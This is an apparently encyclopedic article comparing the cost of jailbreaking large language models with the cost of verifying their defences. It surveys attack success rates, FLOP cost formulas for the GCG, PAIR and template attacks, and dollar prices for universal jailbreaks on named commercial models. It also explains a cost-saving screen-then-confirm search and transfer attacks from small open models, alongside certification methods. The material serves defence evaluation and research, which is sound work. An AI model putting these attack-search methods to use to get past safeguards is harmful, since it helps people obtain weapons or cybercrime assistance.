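# The cost of attacking AI models and the cost of verifying their defences

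## What does it mean to compare the cost of attacking with the cost of verifying?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with ransomware or a biological weapon. They also add filters to catch what the training misses. Other people look for wordings that get past both. Research on adversarial robustness covers both finding inputs that make a model misbehave and showing that none remain. Much of its vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, where an alteration to a picture too slight for a person to notice can change the label the model gives it.

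An attacker and a defender have to establish different kinds of claim. Let S be the set of inputs that an attacker could send to a model, and let B(x) mean that the model misbehaves on input x. The attacker has to show that some input in S works (∃x ∈ S: B(x)). One example is enough, because anyone with access to the model can run it and check the result. A defender who claims robustness has to show that no input in S works (∀x ∈ S: not B(x)). One successful attack refutes that claim, but failed attacks prove it only if they cover every input in S. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Whether the defender's claim must also cost more to establish is a separate question for complexity theory.

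Checking every input in S one at a time is rarely possible. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, write out the same pair of statements for image classifiers, where S is the set of all images within a small distance of a given one. They note that even a simple picture of a handwritten digit can have over 10^200 such neighbours. Text inputs are also too numerous to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) allows 10^100 different prompts of only twenty tokens.

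*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses a harmless rule as its example, that a model must never output the word "purple". An attacker can prove that a defence has failed with a single prompt that produces the word. A defender who asked the model ten thousand questions about grapes and sunsets and never saw "purple" in the answers would still know only about those ten thousand questions. Kim and colleagues note that a defence aims to hold against all attacks, so its score against any one of them is only an upper bound on its real strength.

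### The terms of the contest

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Safeguards* are all the measures meant to stop misuse: refusal training, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, account bans, and fixes for known vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts them by function. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.

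Most single jailbreaks are of little use to someone with a large and dangerous project, who needs many correct answers in a row and often cannot tell a wrong one from a right one. A *universal jailbreak* removes that difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific information. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition: an automatic procedure that turns any question into one that the guarded model answers as an unrestricted model would. A defender who claims only that no universal jailbreak exists is making a weaker claim, which an isolated jailbreak does not disprove. But it is still a claim that something does not exist, and it now covers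 methods of attack, which are harder to list than prompts.

What belongs in S depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can see, change and spend. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that a defence without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key. Threat models for misuse describe people as well as inputs. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

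The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out one common version. The attacker gets up to K responses to each of n harmful requests, a request counts as broken if any of its responses passes a judge's test, and the rate is the number of broken requests divided by n. The rate depends heavily on the budget K. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, raising K from 1 to 90 raises that chance from 1% to about 60% without any improvement in the attack.

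The attack success rate also depends on the test the judge applies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has a meaning only once someone has fixed the criterion for success, the range of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack and the way of combining attempts. They point out that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be a precise criterion but would have nothing to do with safety. The same is true of "purple", which is useful for testing whether a defence can enforce a rule but not whether the rule is a good one.

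### Three things that go by the name of verification

People use "verification" for at least three activities, which differ in price and support different assertions.

A *certificate* is a proof that no input in a defined set changes the model's decision. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives one method, which computes an upper limit on how badly a given network can do on a given input under any permitted change. If the decision stays the same even at that limit, every attack that uses only permitted changes fails, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For images, the set usually contains everything within some distance of the original, and that distance is called the *certified radius*.

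Carlini and colleagues stress that such proofs cover only a specific list of examples, unlike proofs about a cryptographic algorithm. A failure to certify an input is also uninformative because, as Mu and Lim observe, the input may be safe and the method too weak to show it.

Some certificates hold only with a stated confidence. Randomized smoothing decides by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of an input, and it has to estimate that vote by sampling. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies such certificates to fifty harmful prompts at 99% confidence each, and expressly does not claim 99% confidence for all fifty together. With a 1% risk of error for each certificate, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%.

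A *statistical bound* allows some failures in the set but limits how often they happen. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard calculation for a fixed prompt, the Clopper–Pearson interval. The defender samples n responses and counts the harmful ones. If there are none, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful response is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the chosen confidence. For example, if none of 1,000 sampled responses is harmful, the defender can say with 99% confidence that at most about 0.53% of the model's responses to that prompt are harmful.

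The same arithmetic works for prompts drawn at random from, say, a month of ordinary traffic, and the bound then applies to traffic of that sort. But an attacker does not draw prompts at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an adversary who searches for it may find it directly. Even an attacker with no skill can succeed by trying repeatedly. If the true rate of harm is exactly 0.53%, the upper bound from a thousand clean samples, then a thousand further attempts produce at least one harmful answer with probability 99.5%. Clean tests therefore provide little assurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did.

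The third activity is producing a *record of red teaming* that found nothing. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or paying others to, in order to find its weaknesses. Mu and Lim say bluntly that a failed attack shows only that no bad input has turned up yet, and that we have no idea whether one will. The record's weight comes from the effort behind it, so *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats stronger attacks as stronger evidence. The attacks also need to be *adaptive*, meaning designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The defender can assert that these people, with this access and this much time, did not find a jailbreak.

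Applying this to real attackers requires a further assumption about people, which no theorem establishes. Clymer and colleagues state that red team members must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and must have competitive resources and good incentives.

Rigour alone is not enough to rank the three. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, says that testing gives no formal guarantee but still calls it crucial for critical systems. A certificate may hold for every input in a set that no real attacker would keep to, while a red team can attack the whole product, including its login page. Comparing the cost of attack with the cost of verification therefore means little without specifying which claim the defender wants verified and for which threat model.

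The assertion usually ends up in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Its author breaks that broad claim down into smaller ones that someone can test.

### Units of cost

Classical computer security measures a system's strength by its work factor, the computation that an adversary must spend to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, want the same for language models, on the ground that what matters in practice is whether an attack is feasible on a realistic budget, and many attacks are merely possible. Their unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Running text through a model once, a forward pass, costs approximately

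FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The factor 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass, which calculates how the result would shift if the input changed, costs about twice as much as a forward pass.

When an attacker puts a request into a ready-made template and sends it to a model with 8 billion parameters, one attempt with an answer of 250 tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion FLOPs. In a gradient attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and uses its internal calculations to search for a string to add to the request. Ehghaghi and colleagues count one step of this search as 128 trial runs plus a gradient calculation equivalent to three more. On an input of 100 tokens, the step takes 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100, or about 210 trillion FLOPs,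 before the model has written its answer. Both attackers have made one attempt, but the gradient attacker has used more than fifty times as much computation.

Even this ratio depends on which computation is counted. In automated tests, a second model decides whether each attempt worked. If that judge also has 8 billion parameters and reads 2,000 tokens, it adds 32 trillion FLOPs to each attempt, eight times as many as the answer itself requires, and the ratio falls to about seven.

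FLOPs are useful because they do not depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy or money with a price per unit of computing. They do not account for memory limits and delays, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge, and they also exclude labour. Another unit is *queries*, the number of requests sent to the target, which matter because the provider can see them, limit them and ban the account behind them. *Dollars* cover computing, accounts and wages together. *Expert hours* measure the skill an attacker must have or hire.

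These units can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose one attacker runs 500 gradient steps on a private copy of the 8-billion-parameter model and sends the result to the target once. Another has a chatbot reword a request 100 times and sends every version. A specialist spends forty hours writing 300 messages by hand. The gradient attack uses the fewest queries and the specialist uses the most. But the gradient attack uses by far the most computation, about 10^17 FLOPs against roughly 10^15 for either of the others. The order changes again in dollars, because a processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second finishes the gradient search in under twenty minutes, which costs far less than forty hours of a specialist's time. Nguyen and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks, where an equal number of responses need not mean equal computation, since helper models, gradients and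 long answers all add computation.

The defender uses the same mixture of resources. Certificates and statistical bounds take mostly computation, while red teaming takes mostly prize money and people's time, which is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues, who offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, had to estimate participants' time from usage logs, calibrated on what the participants reported. Clymer and colleagues try to express everything in one unit, the time spent evading safeguards. When a red teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the test continues, and the organisers add the time that a real attacker would need to get a new account.

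### Fixed and marginal cost

A single figure for "the cost of a jailbreak" also combines the *fixed cost* of developing an attack once with the *marginal cost* of each further use. If a technique takes 200 hours to find and five minutes to apply, the first harmful answer takes about 200 hours, but the average over a thousand uses is seventeen minutes. Once somebody publishes the technique, everyone else needs only the time to look it up and the five minutes to apply it. The saving depends on universality, because the fixed cost of a technique that works on only one request can't be spread over others.

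Anthropic makes this distinction in a 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. A separate axis measures how much effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to run a working attack with it. Another measures breadth, the number of distinct tasks on which the technique works.

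Defenders also have fixed and marginal costs, though they are divided differently. Training a classifier or recruiting a red team is a fixed cost, and running the classifier on every message is a marginal one. The kind of certificate described above covers one network and one input, so each new input needs its own, and a developer who retrains the network has to start again. A patch that fixes the vulnerability can likewise force the attacker to spend the 200 hours again.

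## What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

In a 2026 study, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to break ten small models that anyone can download. In another, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the flagship models of four companies.

### Computation on small open models

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks. The cheapest, JailBroken, wraps the harmful request in a ready-made template, such as a role-play, and picks another at random after each refusal. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request based on the last refusal. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a gradient attack of the kind described above, appends twenty tokens to the request and swaps them one at a time for others that make a compliant answer more likely.

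With N for a model's parameters and L for the tokens it processes, one step of each attack costs:

- JailBroken: 2·N_target·L_reply + 2·N_judge·L_judge
- PAIR: the same, plus 2·N_rewriter·L_rewriter
- GCG: the same as JailBroken, plus (128 + 3)·2·N_target·L_search

In 128 + 3, the 128 is for the trial runs and the 3 is for the gradient calculation, both from the earlier example. In that example, a search step on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 210 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), a reply took 4 and the judge took 32. A 7-billion-parameter rewriter that handles 1,000 tokens would add 14 TFLOPs.

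Each attack could make up to ten queries per request and stopped at its first success. For each query budget, Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded and the average computation used per request, including failures. Plotting one against the other gives a *risk-compute curve*. They mainly summarise each curve by its *compute to 50% risk*, which is the average computation per request at the smallest query budget where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests.

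The table gives this figure in TFLOPs for HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
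| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Some of the absolute totals do not follow from the formulas, so they should be treated with some caution. A single GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take over 200 TFLOPs, yet the GCG total for the Tulu 3 base model is 59.3. JailBroken's total for the same model is smaller than the compute for one call to the judge. Comparisons between cells are probably more reliable than any single number.

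All of these attacks cost very little money. A full run over the 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for GCG, and an hour or less for each of the other two attacks. If the processor rents for a dollar an hour, GCG costs 1.5 to 5 cents per request and the others cost half a cent at most. Attacks on models of this size can be ranked by how much computation they use, but the differences in cost would hardly deter anyone.

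The ranking also depends on what the comparison holds equal. With ten queries each, PAIR beats JailBroken on the DPO version of Tulu 3, by 75% to 67%, but JailBroken needs only about half as much computation as PAIR to succeed on half of the requests. Giving attacks different numbers of queries distorts the ranking further. Suppose attack A works on 2% of tries and attack B on 10%. If A's inventors allow it 100 tries per request and B's allow ten, A scores 87% and B 65%. With ten tries each, A scores only 18%, compared with B's 65%.

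### What moves the price

*Training stage.* Tulu 3's developers published the model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check. The SFT version was the most robust, and the JailBroken attack's success rate rose from 50% after SFT to 67% after DPO and 90% after RLVR. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to preference data with few attacks in it, and that RLVR's right-or-wrong rewards can displace careful refusals. The cost of jailbreaking an intermediate version is therefore a poor guide to the cost of jailbreaking the version the developer releases.

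The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for JailBroken from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. The largest model has about fifteen times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about fifteen times as much compute. That explains most of GCG's increase and leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for any real gain in resistance. JailBroken still succeeded on 94% of requests at the largest size. If gradient search like GCG takes too much compute on a big model, an attacker can switch to templates like JailBroken's.

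*Transfer.* GCG needs the target's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. An attacker can instead run the search on a small open model and send the finished string to the private one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by searching on Qwen2.5 0.5B and attacking Qwen3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters, so each search step took roughly a sixteenth as much compute. (Their description of the set-up names a different source model, but their results all refer to Qwen2.5 0.5B.) The strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and on 6% of those in a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further searching on the small model didn't help.

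Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. This training raised the compute needed for PAIR by over 40% and for JailBroken by about 15%. But GCG, which never reached a 50% success rate on the ordinary model, reached it on SafeRL with 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language, while GCG produces strings that no person would write.

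*Kind of harm.* For the same SafeRL model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk under JailBroken was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime. Safety training had helped most with harassment. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, it had made the templates more effective per unit of compute than they were on the ordinary model. An average over all categories would hide this difference, and developers presumably worry more about cybercrime than harassment.

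These patterns recurred on JailbreakBench, although the two benchmarks share some requests. All the models were small, and none of the attacks was adapted to a defence. Ten queries is also a very short run for GCG. It swaps one token per step, so after ten steps at least half of its twenty tokens are unchanged. "Not reached" therefore means not reached in ten queries, and a longer search might well succeed.

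### Dollars on commercial models

Nobody outside the company can count the FLOPs a commercial model uses, but anyone can see what they are charged to use it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some put the harmful request inside a story or a document, and others add a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. There are over 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

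The test set held 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running all 1,500 variants on all of them would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. A three-stage filter avoided most of that:

1. Each variant faces eight requests per domain and has to succeed on at least four to go forward in that domain.
2. Survivors face 24 new requests and again have to succeed on half.
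3. Those that remain face all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that succeeds on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The opening stage is cheap and rarely rejects an effective variant. By the binomial formula, a variant that works on 75% of requests fails this stage about 3% of the time, and one that works on 10% passes about 0.5% of the time.

In tests that ended in the week of 13 July 2026, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The money spent on each model works out to about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The red-teamer's 500 variants did far better, with 385 universal in at least one domain for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither random search nor the variants produced a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

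Newer models are not always harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although the ten biology jailbreaks that the red-teamer had found earlier no longer worked on Grok 4.5.

The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Three automated graders scored the answers. When people checked 600 of them, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates hold throughout, a variant has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

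### The price of one jailbreak

An average over dozens of jailbreaks is not quite what an attacker wants to know, since one may be enough. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who works through the pool in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker *screens* each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Candidates that pass go on to be *confirmed* on a larger sample, 103 attempts in all, which is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with conventional error rates. The expected cost is

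price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

where attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8), and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen.

Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, and one in twenty would pass both tests. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker goes through twenty candidates, so the total is 350 attempts, or $70. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the total would be $412. The estimates for the real models show a similar saving. In the four domains where a jailbreak was found, attacking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 with the screen and $719 to $954 without it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is $307 to $581 with the screen and $1,900 to $6,200 without it.

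The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another. This adjustment is debatable, because an attacker's chance of drawing a working candidate at random depends on how many work, not on how similar they are. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to block several similar jailbreaks with one patch.

FAR.AI has published several prices for the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the post that launched the project, gives $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 in the cyber domain, while the screening model gives $206 for cyber. The first two figures are average costs per jailbreak found, but the overall figure counts a jailbreak once even if it works in several domains. If a tester spends $100 in each of five domains and finds ten jailbreaks that work in all five, the average is $10 in each domain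 and $50 overall. The $206 is the expected spend for one attacker to get a first confirmed success, and it includes the larger confirmation sample, a discount for candidates that barely meet the threshold, and the redundancy factor.

The launch post's further claim that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain overstates the result. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and the technical report records none in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

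Where no candidate worked, the technical report gives the price as ">$14.2k". The success rate could still be above zero, so Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that turns a run of failures into an upper limit on the rate, and calculate what the search would cost at that limit. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. But this figure is a lower limit on the *average* cost of a random search, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500.

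The figure is also rough. It is the same whether or not the attacker screens, although the formula implies that an attacker who doesn't screen should pay up to thirteen times as much when almost nothing passes the screen. The figure supports the claim that these models cost far more to break this way than Grok or Gemini, but it is too rough to support a much more precise comparison.

### What the dollar figures leave out

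FAR.AI excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses, including GCG. Timm and colleagues explain that such a search is affordable for a handful of requests but not for thousands of variants. They also say these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. The exclusion therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no recorded jailbreaks.

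The estimates are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, which include the building blocks, the software that combines them and the means of scoring answers. They cover the model's usage fees but not the wages of whoever builds the tools or the cost of any new accounts needed after a ban, so $58 is too low for someone starting from nothing.

The estimate is too high for someone who can copy a working jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI evaluation, found that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. They spent nothing on finding the jailbreak, because someone else had already found it and the developer had not fixed the vulnerability. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for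 their test set.

For models released since July, the evidence comes as success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 18 attempts on average against the first model and 71 against the second. Real attempts don't all have the same chance, since some requests may succeed on the first attempt and others never. These rates also can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because breaking a model's safeguards once is not the same as finding a universal jailbreak.

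### Are the answers any good?

All of these prices are for answers that a grader accepts as harmful, but those answers may be incorrect. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. Answers about weapons are hard to check, so the study used models trained to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

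If a jailbreak makes a model's replies less accurate, each correct reply costs more. When a reply costs c and is correct with probability q, a correct one costs c/q on average, which is still cheap if c is a few cents. Lower accuracy matters more in long projects. If a project has ten steps that are each 90% reliable, all ten succeed 35% of the time, and at 50% reliability they all succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

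Developers can't count on this protection. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. The two results are compatible if stronger models are better at keeping track of the question in a convoluted prompt. The tax may still affect an attacker who chooses a weaker model because it is cheap to break, but it may have little or no effect on one who breaks a leading model.

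FAR.AI's own test does not resolve this for the models whose jailbreaks it priced, because its graders checked whether an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed, but not whether it was accurate. They judged detail against lists of expected content that FAR.AI had compiled from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. An answer that repeated DeepSeek's mistakes could therefore pass, while a better answer could fail because it took a different approach.

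## What does it cost to prove that a neural network resists an attack?

Researchers have developed certificates furthest for image classifiers, where it is easy to define the set of inputs that a proof must cover.

Let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x. The classifier is robust at x within radius ε if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The permitted images x′ form a ball around x, whose shape depends on the distance measure. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows eight steps up or down. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so a big change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel,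 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000.

The usual score is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and provably labels the same way throughout the ball. Robust accuracy, the share still labelled correctly under the best possible attack, is at least as high as certified accuracy and no higher than the accuracy measured under any attack tried so far.

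### Splitting into cases

Exact verification relies on a property of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common type of neuron. A ReLU passes its input on unchanged if the input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. If every neuron stays in one of these two states, active or inactive, the network is a linear function. A standard algorithm such as simplex can then check whether any image in the ball changes the label. The verifier doesn't know the states in advance, so it works through the possibilities:

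1. It computes a range for each neuron's input over the whole ball.
2. It sets aside the neurons whose state is already certain. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a neuron whose input is at least 3, which must be active.
3. It picks an undecided neuron and creates two smaller problems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
4. It solves each problem or splits it again, until it has proved every case safe or found an image that changes the label.

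Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so ten allow up to 1,024 and fifty allow about 10^15. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that a solver may end up trying them all. *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact method, therefore first tries to adjust the values around an undecided neuron, and splits it into separate cases only when repeated adjustments fail. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes *Reluplex* as a form of branch and bound, a search that keeps dividing a problem and discards any part that a quick calculation can settle.

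### Bounding without splitting

The calculation that takes little compute is usually bound propagation, which pushes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Its output is y = 1.5 − a − b, and the label changes if y falls below zero.

Interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, it can guarantee only that y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the network safe. But whenever one neuron is positive the other is zero, so y never falls below 0.5 and the network is safe.

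Linear bound propagation keeps that information. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so y is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. Case-splitting also works. If x is positive, then a = x, b = 0 and y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5, and the negative case is symmetric. Splitting on the sign of x determines which side of zero both neurons are on, so the verifier needs two cases instead of four.

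Interval propagation computes two numbers for each neuron where a prediction needs one, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Linear bounds take more computation and are still loose. At x = 0 both neurons output zero, but the lines allow each an output as high as 0.5. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything. The leading tools therefore compute bounds, split a neuron where the bounds are too loose, and compute them again.

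### What the tools can do in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verification tools every year on cloud machines of equal cost. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

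In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems. It proved that the network had the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so writing a good verifier may now take much less work.

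Some networks can now be verified quickly even though each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases to check. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, which in principle allow 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems under a limit of 116 seconds each, most of them in a few seconds. Complexity theory addresses whether every network could become this easy to verify.

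With harder networks, the tools still run out of time on some images. One benchmark uses two networks of 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 categories, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found typically took about one second each, and its proofs mostly took about 19 seconds. It left 40 of the 200 images undecided at the limit. By these figures, the undecided images used roughly 60% of the computing time. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that were easiest to prove, so the average proof on ordinary test images would take less time.

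The winner proved all 18 properties of the competition's largest network, VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's image transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the 8-billion-parameter language models discussed earlier. With 100 seconds per image and changes of at most 1/255, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result deserves suspicion because the designers had removed nearly all images with known attacks, so a tool that answered "robust" every time would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

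Because of such errors, a proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and Vibecheck gave none. Many verifiers also model the network with exact numbers, while the network itself runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to produce proofs along with their answers.

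### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g without analysing the network. Given an image, g outputs the label that f is most likely to give when random noise is added to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this procedure, but Cohen and colleagues proved the tight one that became standard. If f gives the winning label with probability at least p, then g keeps that label everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

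R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, for instance, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius is 1.

The proof bounds how much a change to the image could reduce the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Changing the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p before the shift, the one whose probability falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Because such a classifier could exist, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

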